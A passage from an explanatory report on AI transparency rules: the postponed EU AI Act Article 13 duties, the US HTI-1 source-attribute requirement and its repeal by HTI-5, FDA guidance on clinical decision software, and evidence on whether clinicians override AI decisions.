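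None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

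### US rules on clinical software

The United States is moving in the opposite direction on AI in health records. A federal rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified record software to provide "source attributes" for tools that predict, for example, which patients will develop sepsis. These attributes include the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, and its training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers had to give users access to a plain-language description but could put it behind a link.

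Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, counts 31 attributes, including known risks and the tool's funding. Some could guide a doctor's decision about a patient, while others, such as funding, are more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool.

In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, finalized a rule that removes this requirement. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, was published on October 28 and takes effect 60 days later, which Nonalgorithmic gives as December 28. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule drops only 14 but still removes the AI requirement. According to Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut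 $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, it also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools as a condition of certification. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not only its AI provisions.

According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC justified the proposal partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for the final rule included that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. ONC also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

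Clinicians rarely opened the cards, which is a good reason to doubt that the cards improved bedside decisions but a weaker reason to abolish them. This fits the wider problem of documentation that never reaches the user. However, a lack of demonstrated benefit isn't evidence that there was none, and ONC could have required a shorter text on the screen instead. Most public commenters opposed the removal, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy AI tools and oversee their safety. These teams can still ask for the same facts. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts, though a hospital with little bargaining power may find that harder.

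The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter to ONC about the proposal, compared the attributes to a nutrition label. The analogy fits the buyer of a predictive tool better than the doctor who uses it. A juice label is accurate for each glass because every glass from the carton contains about the same amount of sugar. A predictive tool can be right about one patient and wrong about the next, and the doctor needs to know whether it is right about the patient she is treating.

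The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, but Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision tools built into health records fall outside its device review. The agency revised its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA may choose not to enforce device rules against some tools that make recommendations, if a healthcare provider is in the loop and the tool meets other conditions, including that it doesn't analyze medical images itself. The provider can protect patients from the tool's errors only by noticing them, and in many of the experiments on reliance, people failed to notice errors.

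In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on software that is a medical device, covering transparency and bias among other subjects. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described it as a draft in May 2026. The FDA has placed the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority documents.

In August 2025, the FDA issued final, nonbinding guidance on what to include in plans for updating AI devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes these "predetermined change control plans", which let a manufacturer change an approved device without a new submission each time, as long as the manufacturer follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The plans include labeling or notification requirements for these changes, which could reduce the risk of clinicians working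 from an outdated description.

### Legal duties and evidence about decisions

Article 13 and the US source attribute rules both require some information about particular conditions. That information is more like the behavior descriptions that helped people in the woodpecker experiment than a one-line warning under a chat window. But people in that experiment saw the description next to the photograph it concerned, and they could correct the error by looking again. Neither set of rules requires the warning to appear with the affected output or limits it to conditions the reader can recognize.

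| | Model Facts label | Article 13 | US source attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General information | Local performance | Expected accuracy | Validation and performance |
| Information about conditions | When not to use the model | Circumstances that affect accuracy or create risks; groups, when appropriate | Known risks and uses outside the tool's scope |
| Intended reader | Clinician | Deployer | Users of the record software |
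| Legal status | Voluntary | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Ends December 28, 2026 |

These duties also do not require anyone to test whether readers make better decisions. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy level against which the provider tested the system, which describes only the system. It also requires the instructions to be comprehensible to deployers, but Hussain and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can understand a fact about an AI without being able to use that fact. HTI-1 similarly required developers to disclose how they had validated a tool, but not to show that the disclosure helped clinicians.

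A provider could run such a trial of its instructions with a hospital's doctors or a company's recruiters, using old cases whose outcomes are known. The trial would need enough cases that meet the conditions stated in the instructions to show whether people overrode the system in those cases and kept following it in the others.

Records from everyday use are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic cites figures from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians let all the AI's approvals stand, they reversed its decision on 22 of every 38 requests it hadn't approved. These figures show that people override an AI when reviewing its decisions is their job. Checking whether they overrode it in the right cases would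 require comparing their decisions with an independent judgment of which treatments the patients needed.
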